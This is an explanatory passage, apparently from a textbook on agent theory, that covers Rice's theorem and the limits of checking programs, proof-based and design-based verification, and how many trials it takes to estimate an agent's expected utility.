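Russell and Subramanian prove that, for agents like the mail sorter, learning can also be guaranteed to produce a program close to the best of a limited kind. If each trained network's accuracy is within 0.01 of that of the most accurate network with the same running time, and each estimate of a network's accuracy is within 0.01 of the truth, the sorter's average score is within 0.03 of the best possible. For some kinds of decision rule, the number of examples needed to get this close grows only polynomially with the complexity of the rules.

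### Checking a program

Before running a program found by search or training, someone may want to check that it pursues the right goal. Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem in 1953 that limits such checks. It concerns properties that depend only on a program's behaviour, meaning which action it eventually outputs after each history. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

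For example, suppose a checker could decide for every program whether it always ends up rolling the robot toward the lamp. To find out whether some program q halts, we could write a new robot program that first runs q and then rolls toward the lamp. The robot would reach the rolling step if q halts and never move if q runs forever. The checker's answer would therefore tell us whether q halts, which no program can decide for every q.

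To prove the theorem for another property, we replace "roll toward the lamp" with the behaviour of any program that has the property. This works as long as a program that never outputs anything lacks the property. If the silent program has it, as with "never rolls away from the lamp", we use the opposite property, because a checker for one also checks for the other.

Having a near-best policy for a stated goal is a property of this kind. If some programs have such a policy and others don't, Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for every program.

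But we don't need to check all programs. The robot's program "go where the lamp is" has only two possible histories, and we can prove with a few lines of arithmetic that its expected utility is 0.9. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes a program that speeds up a calculation by going through proofs in order. It looks for programs that provably give the same outputs as a slow original and have provable limits on their running times, then runs the one with the lowest limit. This method works even though no checker can decide for every pair of programs whether their outputs are always the same, because it uses only the pairs for which it finds a proof.

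Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to every trait. For example, whether the robot moves within a million steps of seeing the lamp depends on timing, and we can find out by running the program for a million steps on each of the two histories. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) argues that the theorem can't in general settle whether a test exists for traits such as being contained or moral. Fox was responding to Alfonseca and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that a general method for controlling intelligent machines would solve the halting problem. Fox adds that proofs may well be possible for certain designs and certain requirements, such as being able to switch the machine off. Someone would first have to state the requirement precisely enough for a proof.

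Engineers can design programs to make proofs about them easier. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a program can qualify for AIXItl by checking its own estimate in every cycle and outputting 0 whenever it can't justify a higher one. It is then easy to prove that its estimates are never too high, however complicated the rest of the program is. Similarly, a warehouse robot could use a large neural network to choose a speed, and a few lines of code to order a stop if the network's output is above the limit or arrives late. Those lines guarantee that the program never orders a speed above the limit, whatever the network outputs, but not that the robot delivers any parcels.

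Writing a program in a language where every program halts also helps, since anyone can run it on a given history and see what it does. But some questions about its behaviour remain undecidable. For example, a program could run q for as many steps as there are entries in the history, then roll away from the lamp if q has halted and toward it otherwise. This program always gives an answer, but it rolls toward the lamp after every history only if q never halts.

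If the robot has a limited life or a fixed memory, a checker can in principle go through every case. A controller with 20 memory states and ten possible observations has 200 table entries, which a computer can check in an instant. A laptop with 16 gigabytes has far too many states for this, so checking what it will do depends on finding a proof that covers many states at once.

Trials are often more practical than proofs. If a program's score always lies between 0 and 1, about 26,500 independent trials are enough to estimate its expected utility to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, however complicated the program is. The trials must use the same environments that the program will later face, and they don't show whether another program would do better on the same machine. They can also miss rare disasters. A program that fails catastrophically once in a million runs has about a 97% chance of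 completing all 26,500 trials without such a failure.
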